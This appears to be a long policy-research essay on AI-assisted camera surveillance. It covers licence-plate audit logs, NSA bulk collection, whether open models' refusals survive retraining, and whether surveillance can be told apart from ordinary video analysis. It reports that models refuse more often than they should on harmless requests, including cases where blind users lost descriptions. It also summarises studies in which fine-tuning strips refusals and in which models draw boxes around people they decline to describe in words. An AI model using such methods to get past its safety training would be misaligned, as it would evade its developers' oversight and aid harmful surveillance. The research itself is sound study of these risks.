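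Logs sometimes lead to punishment. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that several police forces in Georgia have recently audited their searches, and that officers have been fired or arrested. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), from the libertarian law firm Institute for Justice, lists more than 100 incidents, including officers stalking romantic partners and police stopping the wrong people.

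Flock has presented the rise in detected misuse as a sign that its audit tool works. The ACLU of South Dakota's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. An auditor could find out by checking a random sample of searches against case files.

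Even a complete log can contain little useful information. About 20 percent of the searches that the EFF examined gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect". Flock has said it will make officers choose a specific crime, but an officer who is stalking someone can choose a false one. Police can also withhold the useful parts. When El Cajon, California, released its logs in February 2026, it blacked out every reason and number plate, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026).

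The logs may also miss automatic monitoring. Plate readers compare each passing car with lists of wanted vehicles. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes one such list, used nationwide, that targets immigrants on behalf of the federal immigration police. No officer types in a reason when a camera checks a plate against that list. A model told once to watch for a certain kind of person would present the same problem, because a single log entry could lead to thousands of alerts.

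Sharing camera data with other agencies makes local oversight harder. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilians audit its searches, looks for unusual patterns and publishes information about its system. But DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that these checks do not cover the thousands of outside agencies that can search the town's cameras. The EFF found that federal immigration agents had obtained data through local police, who ran searches for them or lent them logins. A city that wants its rules to hold therefore has to limit outside access.

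Logging would have some advantages for vision-language models, because an officer has to tell the model what to look for. A record of that question would usually be more informative than a log entry such as "investigation". But if the model runs on the agency's own computers, the agency can switch the log off. A law could require an outside body to keep a copy, and could make evidence from unlogged searches inadmissible. The inadmissibility rule would matter to an agency that wants convictions, but hardly at all to one that only wants to know who attended a meeting.

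### When the state is the violator

Patel's best objection to relying on the law is the example of the phone-records programme that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The National Security Agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It relied on the Patriot Act, arguing that some of the records might be relevant to a future investigation. The programme ran for years under secret court orders. It was subject to a law, a court and oversight by Congress, but the public did not know how the government was interpreting the law.

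A law on video would have to say explicitly that analysis by a machine counts as surveillance, because officials have used a definition of collection that excludes it. emptysqua.re's *What Does Privacy Mean Now* recounts a 2013 Senate hearing at which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA did not collect any type of data on millions of Americans. After the disclosures, Clapper defended his answer by citing a 1982 military manual under which data counts as "collected" only once a human analyst reads it. Under that definition, an agency could have a model watch every street camera in the country, and only the footage an analyst viewed would count as collected.

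Secrecy made lawsuits nearly useless as well. Earlier in 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. Until Snowden's leak, the ACLU could not show that the NSA had collected the group's phone records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and within weeks Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection.

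People disagree about how much Congress achieved by ending the bulk collection of phone records. The Contrarian's *The New Surveillance State* argues that almost nothing changed, because Congress ended only that programme. It kept Section 702, a law under which agencies collect some Americans' emails and calls while targeting foreigners, and renewed it in 2024. Agencies can still buy data from brokers, and many of the court rulings that define what is lawful remain secret. The law failed to prevent the abuse, but it did end the bulk collection after the programme became public and a court ruled against it.

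The reply to Patel is that governments need more than a model that will analyse footage, and that courts, budgets and camera owners can all obstruct them. Budgets are probably the weakest of these constraints. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) observes that in 2013 surveillance was limited by how much material people could review. AI reduces the need for that labour, so a legislature that once protected people from surveillance by refusing to hire more analysts now has to ban it.

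Control of the cameras looks more durable. The NSA could get phone records from a few companies without the public noticing, but street cameras are in plain view and city councils often pay for them, so residents can object without waiting for a leak. Austin, Evanston and Eugene cancelled or declined to renew their Flock contracts after local campaigns that drew on the EFF's research. Axios reported that DeFlock, a national group that opposes the cameras, counted 23 cases between July and mid-August 2026 in which governments ended or rejected contracts or switched cameras off. Flock announced that it would keep data for less time, though a company can reverse that decision more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

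Cancelling one supplier's contract may not end the surveillance. WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* describes competitors moving in, and many police forces already combine plate readers with face recognition, drones and other tools. Federal agencies can also use their own cameras or ask businesses for footage. Local control works best when the council's rule covers every supplier and every outside user.

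Courts help most when an agency needs something from them, such as a conviction or a warrant. They can also order an agency to stop, but someone first has to discover the programme and overcome the government's claims of secrecy. Punishing the agency is harder still. Even the EU's AI Act, which allows very large fines for companies, leaves each member state to decide how far its public bodies can be fined.

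### Where courts are not independent

All of this assumes that a judge can rule against the government and expect it to obey. Where judges can't do this, a ban on live face recognition restrains only the agencies that the leadership wants to restrain. A log of police searches may help the leadership supervise its officers, but it won't protect a dissident who appears in it. The law may even require surveillance, as China's rules for companies that host AI models do.

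Democracies can help a little by restricting what their companies sell abroad, through export controls or conditions on particular contracts. The EU's AI Act doesn't appear to do this, because it covers systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A European company could apparently sell a foreign police force a system that would be illegal at home. Even if that gap were closed, the foreign police could still use open models.

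The remaining limits are practical, such as the cost of computers, a shortage of engineers and the system's mistakes. People can also take precautions. The EFF advises American protesters to walk, cycle, share a car or park some distance away, so that plate readers don't record their own cars near a demonstration. These precautions are less useful against a model that can follow a pedestrian between cameras by their clothing.

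## Whether refusals and other built-in limits survive release

Even if no court will restrain an agency, its model might refuse to help. The first of the three disputed questions is whether the model will keep refusing once the agency can retrain it. Researchers have tested this many times on models that write text, usually with requests for help with weapons, hacking or other crimes, and retraining has nearly always overcome the limits. They have done far less testing on models that analyse images.

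### What refusal training changes

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it processes a huge amount of text and, in a vision-language model, pictures. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. The developer gives the model requests it should decline and adjusts the weights until declining becomes the most likely response. This changes how the model tends to respond but has much less effect on what it can do, because most of what it learned in pretraining stays in place.

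The privacy test *MultiPriv*, which uses 40 invented people, shows the difference between refusing a task and being unable to do it. GPT-5 refused 45 percent of the tasks that involved linking information to a person and got 46 percent right overall, but it was right on 91 percent of those it answered. Some of that gap may arise because GPT-5 refused the harder tasks, but a model that lacked the ability would be unlikely to have scored so well on the rest. GPT-5 also refused more often when set to reason for longer before answering, from 30 percent of the tasks at the lowest setting to 68 percent at the highest, although the setting adds nothing to what the model knows.

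Refusals can also depend on the form of the answer. Many vision-language models can either describe things in a picture or mark them with a point or a box. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked two closed and three open models 15,401 harmful questions about direct harm, prejudice and the safety of robots. They requested each answer once in words and once as a mark on the picture. On average, the models refused 31 to 59 percentage points less often when they had to mark something.

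Researchers showed a model a picture of a divided neighbourhood and asked which group of people uses drugs. The model replied in words that the picture offered no evidence for such a judgement, but it drew a box when asked for one. On the questions about prejudice, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89 percent of the time when answering in words and 15 percent of the time when answering with boxes. Another open model, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning favoured refusing in 64.5 percent of these cases, yet the model marked somebody or something in more than 99 percent of them. This is a serious weakness for camera use because tracking systems rely more on boxes than on text.

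Shayegani and colleagues think the gap arises because developers train models to refuse in text but teach them to mark images separately, using examples that contain few refusals. They largely closed the gap in two of the open models by training them on refusals in both tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused 93 percent of the prejudiced requests for a box. It also refused 25 percent of harmless requests on a separate test, up from 15 percent, but its accuracy at locating ordinary objects barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.4 percent. Developers would want to preserve that ability, but it would also remain available to anyone who could remove the refusals.

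Once the weights are public, anyone can try to remove the model's refusals. This takes far less training than the developer used to build the skill that the refusals block, because the model already has that skill.

### The study of 21 open models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how easily this happens. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the settings that did the most damage, as a determined attacker would.

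They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They also excluded any alteration that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that rule, the results would have included models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be much help.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Those with seven or eight billion weights and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

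University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* slightly oversimplifies by presenting this as a finding about safety protections in some of the world's most widely used models. The models had at most eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Several were base models, which their developers had not yet trained to act as assistants and which had few refusals to lose. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before tampering. But larger models do not seem to be safer. In preliminary tests, two models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93 after tampering.

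Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model with defences against tampering added by other researchers. The most successful defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45 percent to 18 percent, so few people would choose to download it. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful.

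The defences had some effect. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. An agency has no reason to weaken its attack, though a careless user might attempt nothing stronger. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a model stays safe after release.

The study covers only limits that work through refusal. It does not test models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

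### How much retraining the best methods withstand

The official assessments agree that people can remove safeguards, but their findings on how much the newer defences help are less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies the real-world effectiveness of measures against the misuse of open models as a key gap in the evidence. This is partly because nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a defence that has stopped every attack its inventors tried will fail against the next one.

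Unlearning tries to suppress a dangerous ability after a model has learned it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of retraining when outside researchers attack them (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues found that a few dozen steps usually undo ordinary methods.

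The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Outsiders' results probably differ partly because inventors tend to test the attacks they designed the defence against, while outsiders look for others. An agency would also be attacking as an outsider, so the outsiders' figure is the better guide.

Several hundred steps is a very low barrier, since Casper and colleagues think even thousands may take only minutes. The filtered biology models described earlier resisted attack for much longer, but attacking them still took few resources.

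These assessments are less independent than they look. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the *Singapore Consensus*, which takes the figure of several hundred steps from a review he wrote with colleagues. He also helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and the study of 21 models. However, the review draws on experiments by many groups, and no outside test seems to have found a refusal that lasts.

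### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer that expects its model's refusals to fail can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not enough money to build such a model from scratch.

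Their first finding was that, after further training, the model refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and still did as well as before on a test of general science. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, but the retrained version did better than the human experts.

They then trained the model to be better at the dangerous work itself. It improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own tests, and about level with o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It barely improved in hacking, where it had never refused the exercises and had failed because of more general faults, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early.

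OpenAI's threshold for serious concern, "High" capability, is roughly the point at which a model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice real help in making a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open models could already do nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

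OpenAI released gpt-oss because the model was not very dangerous even at its most capable. Its refusals had already failed the test. Wallace and colleagues' results don't support the idea that techniques for making models resist tampering worked, though a reader could get that impression from Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who mention the gpt-oss result just after listing such techniques. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology data by about half before training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable closed model trained without that cut.

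A low ceiling in one model doesn't protect people from the next, which may be more capable. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually cross the threshold. Developers would have to repeat Wallace's test for each release, but few run such tests. When Casper and colleagues looked, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm. In July 2026 the *Singapore Consensus* still described such testing as uncommon.

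### What the tests can show for surveillance

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often an open vision-language model still refuses to track or identify people after it is retrained. Such a test would settle the question for cameras. The 21 models in the Waterloo study and the gpt-oss models handle only text, and the harms OpenAI measured were biological weapons and hacking.

Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the closest experiment. They retrained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that accepts pictures, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about ordinary pictures unrelated to race. Another AI model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely harmful. The average rating rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after.

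When Gulati and Raval asked questions without pictures, the same model averaged only 41.2. In their lightest version of the training, the contrast was sharper, at 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without. A developer who tested that version with text alone would have concluded that the training had changed almost nothing. Gulati and Raval also tried to repair the model, which reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

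This test measured how offensive the model's answers became, not whether it would agree to track anyone. But it suggests that the text-only studies, if anything, understate how easily refusals fail in models that process images. The way developers install refusals also gives little reason to expect them to last longer in these models. Shayegani and colleagues taught their models to refuse by retraining only the part that handles language, not the part that processes images, so the refusals are stored in the same sort of network as those that failed in all the text models.

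For now, open models rarely refuse this kind of work. In *MultiPriv*, Qwen3-VL-8B refused about half of one percent of the linking tasks and scored 87 percent, while Llama 4 refused almost none. An agency that downloaded either model would have almost no refusals to remove. The test used tidy images of invented people, so it does not prove that these models could follow someone through poor street footage. But because the models already do well at connecting pictures of the same person, a developer could not offer the kind of reassurance that OpenAI gave about biology.

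Developers could add refusals, and Shayegani and colleagues' results suggest that this would be fairly easy. Developers would then have to decide which requests to refuse, which is harder for requests about camera footage than for those about weapons.

### Whom a modest cost deters

Suppose a developer did add such refusals, and removing them took a few hundred dollars and someone who knows how to train a model. Those requirements would matter far more to some users than to others.

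Bengio, Clare and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, so a stalker who wants to follow a former partner through a few cameras might well give up. But someone else could remove the safeguards for them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and have shared such models with others. If the same happened with vision models, the stalker would only need to find one and run it, which would still be an obstacle for someone with no technical knowledge, but a much smaller one.

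Refusals could do more against a police officer who misuses the department's system. The officers who used licence plate searches to stalk their partners relied on software their employer had installed, and they could not have retrained it. A department might keep a model's refusals in place to prevent such misuse and the bad publicity it would bring. The refusals would then work much as they do on a company's server, because the person typing the request does not control the weights. But they would protect people only from the officer, since the department can remove them at any time.

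A small firm, such as a landlord who wants to know which tenants have overnight guests, could afford a few hundred dollars. It probably employs nobody who can train a model, so it would buy a finished product, and its choice would depend on what the seller had done to the model. A firm that trains its own model might remove the limits by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A shop owner who adapted a model to recognise stock could end up with one that refuses less, without intending or noticing it.

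A company that sells software to the police is much harder to deter. It has engineers, and it pays for the retraining once, however many customers it has:

- cost per customer = cost of removing the limit ÷ number of customers

If developers managed to make removing a model's built-in limits cost $1 million, a company with 2,000 police departments as customers would pay $500 per department. It would pay only once, whereas a warrant requirement applies to every search. Bad publicity or a developer's licence might still deter the company, but the technical barrier would add little further deterrence.

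The cost of removing these limits would be trivial for a national agency. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take so much computing and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is partly good news for biological weapons, because it keeps the largest models away from most lone attackers, but it is much less comforting for surveillance, where the well-resourced actor people fear most is the state. The government in the original question could remove a limit in an afternoon, though the limit would still be worth having if it stopped stalkers and landlords.

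## Whether surveillance can be separated from ordinary video analysis

Even if nobody could remove a model's limits, a developer could not train it to refuse surveillance until somebody had defined surveillance in terms of the images and text the model receives. Defining what to refuse is fairly easy for instructions on making a virus, because they are dangerous whoever reads them. It is much harder for a description of people walking through a door, because whether that is harmful depends on who reads it and why.

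### One request from four users

A vision-language model could be given the feed from a camera above a building's entrance and the instruction "Describe each person who enters and what they are carrying". For one frame, the model might answer "a woman of about thirty in a green coat, with a black backpack and a rolled-up banner". At least four kinds of user could want that answer.

| User | Purpose | How long | What happens to the answer |
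|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Notice large empty bags after a series of thefts | Opening hours | Staff delete it that night |
| Care home | Notice strangers, or a resident coming in without a coat | Day and night | The manager keeps it for a week |
| Blind person | Find out who is at the door | A few seconds | The person hears it once |
| Government agency | Work out who attends a group's meetings | Months | Analysts link it to number plates and phone records |

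The frame and the wording could be the same in all four cases. A model's chance of refusing depends only on its input, so if the shop and the agency send the same input:

- chance of refusing the agency = chance of refusing the shop

Training can make the model more or less likely to refuse, but it can't make the model refuse the agency more often than it refuses the shop or the blind person. A developer who wanted it to refuse the agency nine times in ten would have to let it refuse the other two just as often.

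Requests may contain clues to their purpose, such as a sign on the building or an instruction that mentions a protest. But the agency decides what to send, so it can crop out the sign, submit one frame at a time, and give no reason or a false one. A developer could train the model to refuse all pictures of mosques and union offices, but the model would then also refuse to help the guard at a mosque that has a camera at its own door for fear of an attack.

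The agency can link the model's answers without using the model. If it saves each description with the time, it can use an ordinary database to find the man with a walking stick and a brown satchel who comes every Tuesday, and compare his arrival times with plate-reader records from the same street. A single frame shows almost nothing that would make this mass surveillance.

A company that hosts a model can supply some of the missing context, but a downloaded model has no host to do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, because often no single message reveals that a user intends harm. The tests of this safeguard cover self-harm and violence, but a host could also combine warning signs to detect months of questions about one doorway. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily with users the company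 has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Comparison with biology and hacking

Data filtering works best on whole fields of science, as in the biology experiment. Casper and colleagues find that it is much less effective against tendencies such as writing toxic text or agreeing to harmful requests. It has also failed for niche scientific topics. It is not yet known whether filtering works for abilities such as hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones.

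Filtering training data isn't suited to preventing camera surveillance. An agency needs a model with both the ability to describe people and the propensity to do so for that agency. The ability is tied to nearly everything else people want from a vision model. O'Brien and colleagues could find documents about dangerous biology with a list of technical terms because few other documents contain those terms, but no such list would pick out the pictures from which a model learns to describe a woman with a backpack. A developer who wanted to remove that skill would have to remove most pictures of people from the training data.

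Casper and colleagues treat whether a model can learn a dangerous ability from harmless data as an open question. In the case of surveillance it almost certainly can, because a model learns to describe clothes, bags and actions from ordinary captioned photographs.

Surveillance is probably even harder to separate from ordinary video analysis than hacking is from security testing. A program that breaks into a computer is recognisable as an attack, even if a defender wrote it to test their own company's network. But a description of a woman in a green coat would look the same in a shop's log and in a police file.

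Some parts of surveillance may still be separable from ordinary video analysis. Henderson and colleagues blocked a small model from learning to identify gender while keeping its ability to identify profession, but each task had a short list of possible answers. To apply this to surveillance, a developer would need to find a part of it that is similarly well defined.

### How much of computer vision concerns people

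Developers may be unwilling to give up analysing people because it is a major branch of computer vision. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, Nature, 2025) covers more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The technologies included tools for detecting faces and limbs, spotting people as they shop or attend group events, and analysing homes, streets and offices.

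The researchers also read a random sample of 100 papers and patents, and found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans. They did this by hand partly because the field's jargon hides its interest in people, according to 404 Media. Papers on "object detection", for example, often count people as objects. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, thinks this makes it easier to ignore what a method might do to people. Because of this jargon, anyone filtering training data by searching for words like "surveillance" would also miss much of the relevant research.

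The figures for the sample measure how often researchers extract data about people, which is a much broader category than surveillance. Research on helping driverless cars detect pedestrians would presumably count. The figures therefore don't quite support the claim of Abeba Birhane, another of the researchers, who told Trinity College Dublin that they had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the usual story that only a small portion of computer-vision research is harmful.

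CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition. It studied English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 and counted only work on algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It notes that even these often have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs. Two careful studies drew the boundary in very different places, which suggests that a developer would also find it hard to draw.

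The study by Kalluri and colleagues has other limits. Part of the fivefold rise may reflect growth of the field as a whole. A patent may cite a paper without depending on it, and a company may never build what it patents. Estimates from a sample of 100 documents could also be off by several percentage points. The data end in 2020, before vision-language models became common, and they concern research papers rather than the photographs and captions used to train a model. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examines the military and surveillance ties of conference sponsors. Those ties can show who is interested in the field, but not whether its methods for surveillance can be separated from those for ordinary video analysis.

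Still, the study is good evidence that surveillance and ordinary video analysis overlap. A developer who removed every capability that extracts data about people would lose a large part of computer vision, including much that nobody would call surveillance.

### Naming a person from a face

The most promising capability to remove is face identification, which means working out who someone is from a picture of their face. It is much narrower than describing a scene, and because the answer is a name, a developer can collect examples and check whether the model gives one. Most users would also lose little. The shop can look for large bags without knowing anyone's name. The care home and the blind person might miss it, because they would like to know when a visitor is a resident's daughter or an old friend.

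Several companies already make this separation. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, Claude refuses to name people in images. But it can give the coordinates of things in a picture and approximate counts of objects, and developers can send up to 600 images in one request. Amazon's Nova models also refuse to name anyone in images, documents or videos, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

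OpenAI tested whether its first GPT-4 model that accepted images would refuse to identify people, using pictures of celebrities, politicians and, to represent private individuals, its own employees. The company could steer the model to refuse more than 98 percent of the time. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports similar tests of two later models. Both refused essentially every ordinary request to identify someone. When testers phrased the requests to get round the refusal, o3 still refused 95 percent and o4-mini 88 percent, compared with 77 percent for the older o1.

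The same report covers another fairly narrow target, which OpenAI calls ungrounded inference: drawing conclusions that a picture can't support, such as answering "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" The model o3 refused 99 percent of ordinary requests of this kind and 92 percent of adversarial ones. Such refusals would not stop an agency from recording who entered a building, but they might stop an officer from using the model to judge which visitors looked suspicious.

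OpenAI's results show that a developer can define these targets well enough to train and test a model on them. Users of these models can't change the weights, so the results don't show whether the refusals would survive retraining.

Open models vary more. In the *MultiPriv* test, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 4 almost never refused to link information to a person. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and *MultiPriv* instructed it to count statements such as "I cannot provide personal information". A model that was unable to answer and said so might therefore have been counted as refusing. This could inflate the refusal rates of the cautious models, but it strengthens the finding that these two open models hardly refused.

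Some older open models wrongly refuse many neutral questions about people. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) asked six models neutral questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49 to 65 percent of the questions, depending on the group, and Qwen2-VL refused 35 to 51 percent. The other four, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 percent.

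Models that refused more often did not always judge people less. On some questions, Qwen2-VL associated grooming and facial expression with character, while other models described only clothing and setting. OpenAI trains its models to refuse inferences much like these. A developer who wanted to separate description from judgement would want almost the opposite of Qwen2-VL's behaviour.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

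Refusals can also deprive blind users of useful descriptions. Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, took part in a trial of GPT-4's ability to describe images and called it "extraordinary". The model then stopped describing people's faces to him because OpenAI had restricted how it handled them, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*. OpenAI wanted to prevent broad use of the model for face recognition, but Mosen also lost descriptions that would not have named anyone.

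Refusals can even get in the way of protecting privacy. Before posting a photograph, someone might ask a model to list the private things visible in it. *PriCBMs* (2026) tested models on a similar task, picking the privacy-related categories that applied to each picture. The hosted models often refused, perhaps because of their safety training, and the paper leaves out accuracy scores for any model that refused more than 90 percent of the time. The models that ran on the researchers' own computers answered for every picture.

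Adding an image to a request can make a model more likely to refuse it, even if the image is blank. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested open models on 1,319 harmless requests from a public collection, once as text alone and again with various additions. The table shows the share of requests that each of three models refused.

| Model | Text alone | With a blank image | With a photograph |
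|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 15.5% |

These models also refused more of the harmful requests when an image came with them. The blank image had nearly the same effect as the photograph, so the image's content can explain little of the change. Adding text instead of an image raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests even further, to 29.6 percent. Models whose refusal thresholds shift this easily are poorly suited to drawing a distinction as fine as the one between a shop and an agency.

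Another drawback is that refusal rates differed between ethnic groups in tests by Liao and colleagues. Phi-3.5-Vision refused most often, 64.7 percent of the time, when the pictures showed Asian people. The gap between groups also appeared when they replaced their computer-generated pictures with real photographs. If the model behaved the same way when describing visitors to a blind user, the user would be less likely to get a description of an Asian visitor than of some others.

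Developers can reduce these errors. OpenAI's o3 wrongly refused about 16 percent of the harmless requests in the company's standard test in 2025, most of which probably had nothing to do with images. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones. Better models can use the clues in a request more effectively, but that doesn't help when nothing in the request indicates whether it is harmful.

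Even a small error rate matters when most users are harmless. Suppose the model could somehow recognise surveillance, and that one request in 1,000 came from someone conducting it. If the model refused 95 percent of those requests and 5 percent of the others, then out of 100,000 requests it would refuse 95 from people conducting surveillance and 4,995 from everyone else. About 98 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. A developer might accept that to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, which could kill a great many people, but few would accept it for analysing doorbell camera footage.

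Refusal is easier to justify when a user asks the model to name people. The model can recognise the request without guessing the user's purpose, and most harmless users can manage without the answer. A developer can therefore reasonably block face identification, even if doing so inconveniences some blind people and care homes.

### Following someone without a name

Drawing that line would do little to stop an agency from naming people, because specialised face-recognition programs can do it better than vision-language models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, compared open models with specialised programs on six standard collections of faces. The open models picked up useful information about faces but lagged behind the specialised programs where the task demanded high precision. The open models had no extra training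 for the task. Such training might narrow the gap, but an agency would have little reason to try it.

The agency could match faces with a specialised program and use the vision-language model only to describe what people do and carry, so the model would never have to name anyone. A refusal to name people would be more useful against someone who has only a chatbot, such as a man who photographs a stranger on a train and wants to know who she is.

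An agency can also follow people for a long time before it needs to know their names. American police already have a tool for this, Veritone's Track, which finds people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories but can't search by skin colour, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) reports that at least a dozen American states limit face recognition, and that some police forces have turned to Track instead. Most of those laws don't cover Track because it doesn't rely on biometric data.

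The search menu in Veritone's Track covers much of the doorway request. Futurism lists options such as backpack, briefcase, handbag, hat and scarf, with further menus for the colour, sleeves and type of a person's clothes. The user picks from the matches to piece together a person's route. Biometric Update reports that federal prosecutors have used Track in criminal investigations, and that Veritone advertises it as a way for investigators to trace routes without any personally identifiable information. That claim holds only until somebody learns the person's name, for instance from a card payment or a parked car, because the whole route can then be linked to that name.

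A few ordinary details can single someone out. Suppose a model sorts visitors by eight coat colours, six kinds of bag, five hairstyles and three builds, which gives 720 combinations. If 200 people entered a building and the combinations were equally common, any one visitor would have about a 76 percent chance of matching nobody else. In practice, common items such as black coats would lower that chance, but the model can also mention rarer details, such as a torn sleeve or a limp, that would raise it.

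A developer could try to block comparison too, by training the model never to indicate whether two pictures show the same person. This would restrict the model less than blocking description would, and it would obstruct one direct way of tracking people. But the agency could ask for a detailed description of each picture separately and compare the texts with another program. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the descriptions vaguer. "A person with a bag" might be enough for a shop that only counts bags, but a blind person wants the same details as the agency, such as the green coat and the banner.

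## How capable a model surveillance needs and what it costs to run

An agency can record those details only if it has a model that can detect them and enough money to run that model on all its cameras. The makers of closed models can delay the agency by refusing to help, but only if open models can't yet do the work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag, researchers can take an open model's score on a test and find the first closed model that did as well:

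- lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first reached that score

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, which uses an index that combines many tests. The group's earlier figure, from October 2025, was about three months.

Other estimates are as high as ten months, partly because of the tests they use. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. According to FutureSearch, the US government's AI testing centre also used less public tests and put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

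The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for hacking. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

An open model can match a closed model from a few months earlier and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will need to reach that score.

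Patel's figure of 12 months is higher than all of these. A shorter lag strengthens his argument, because an agency refused a closed model would wait less time.

Most of these tests involve text, code or mathematics, so they may be a poor guide to how well models analyse camera feeds. Epoch AI has a mainly visual test, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture. Open models trail by about seven months on this test. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean a large difference in scores. But furniture photographed for a test is much easier to see than a pedestrian at night.

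### Tests on surveillance footage

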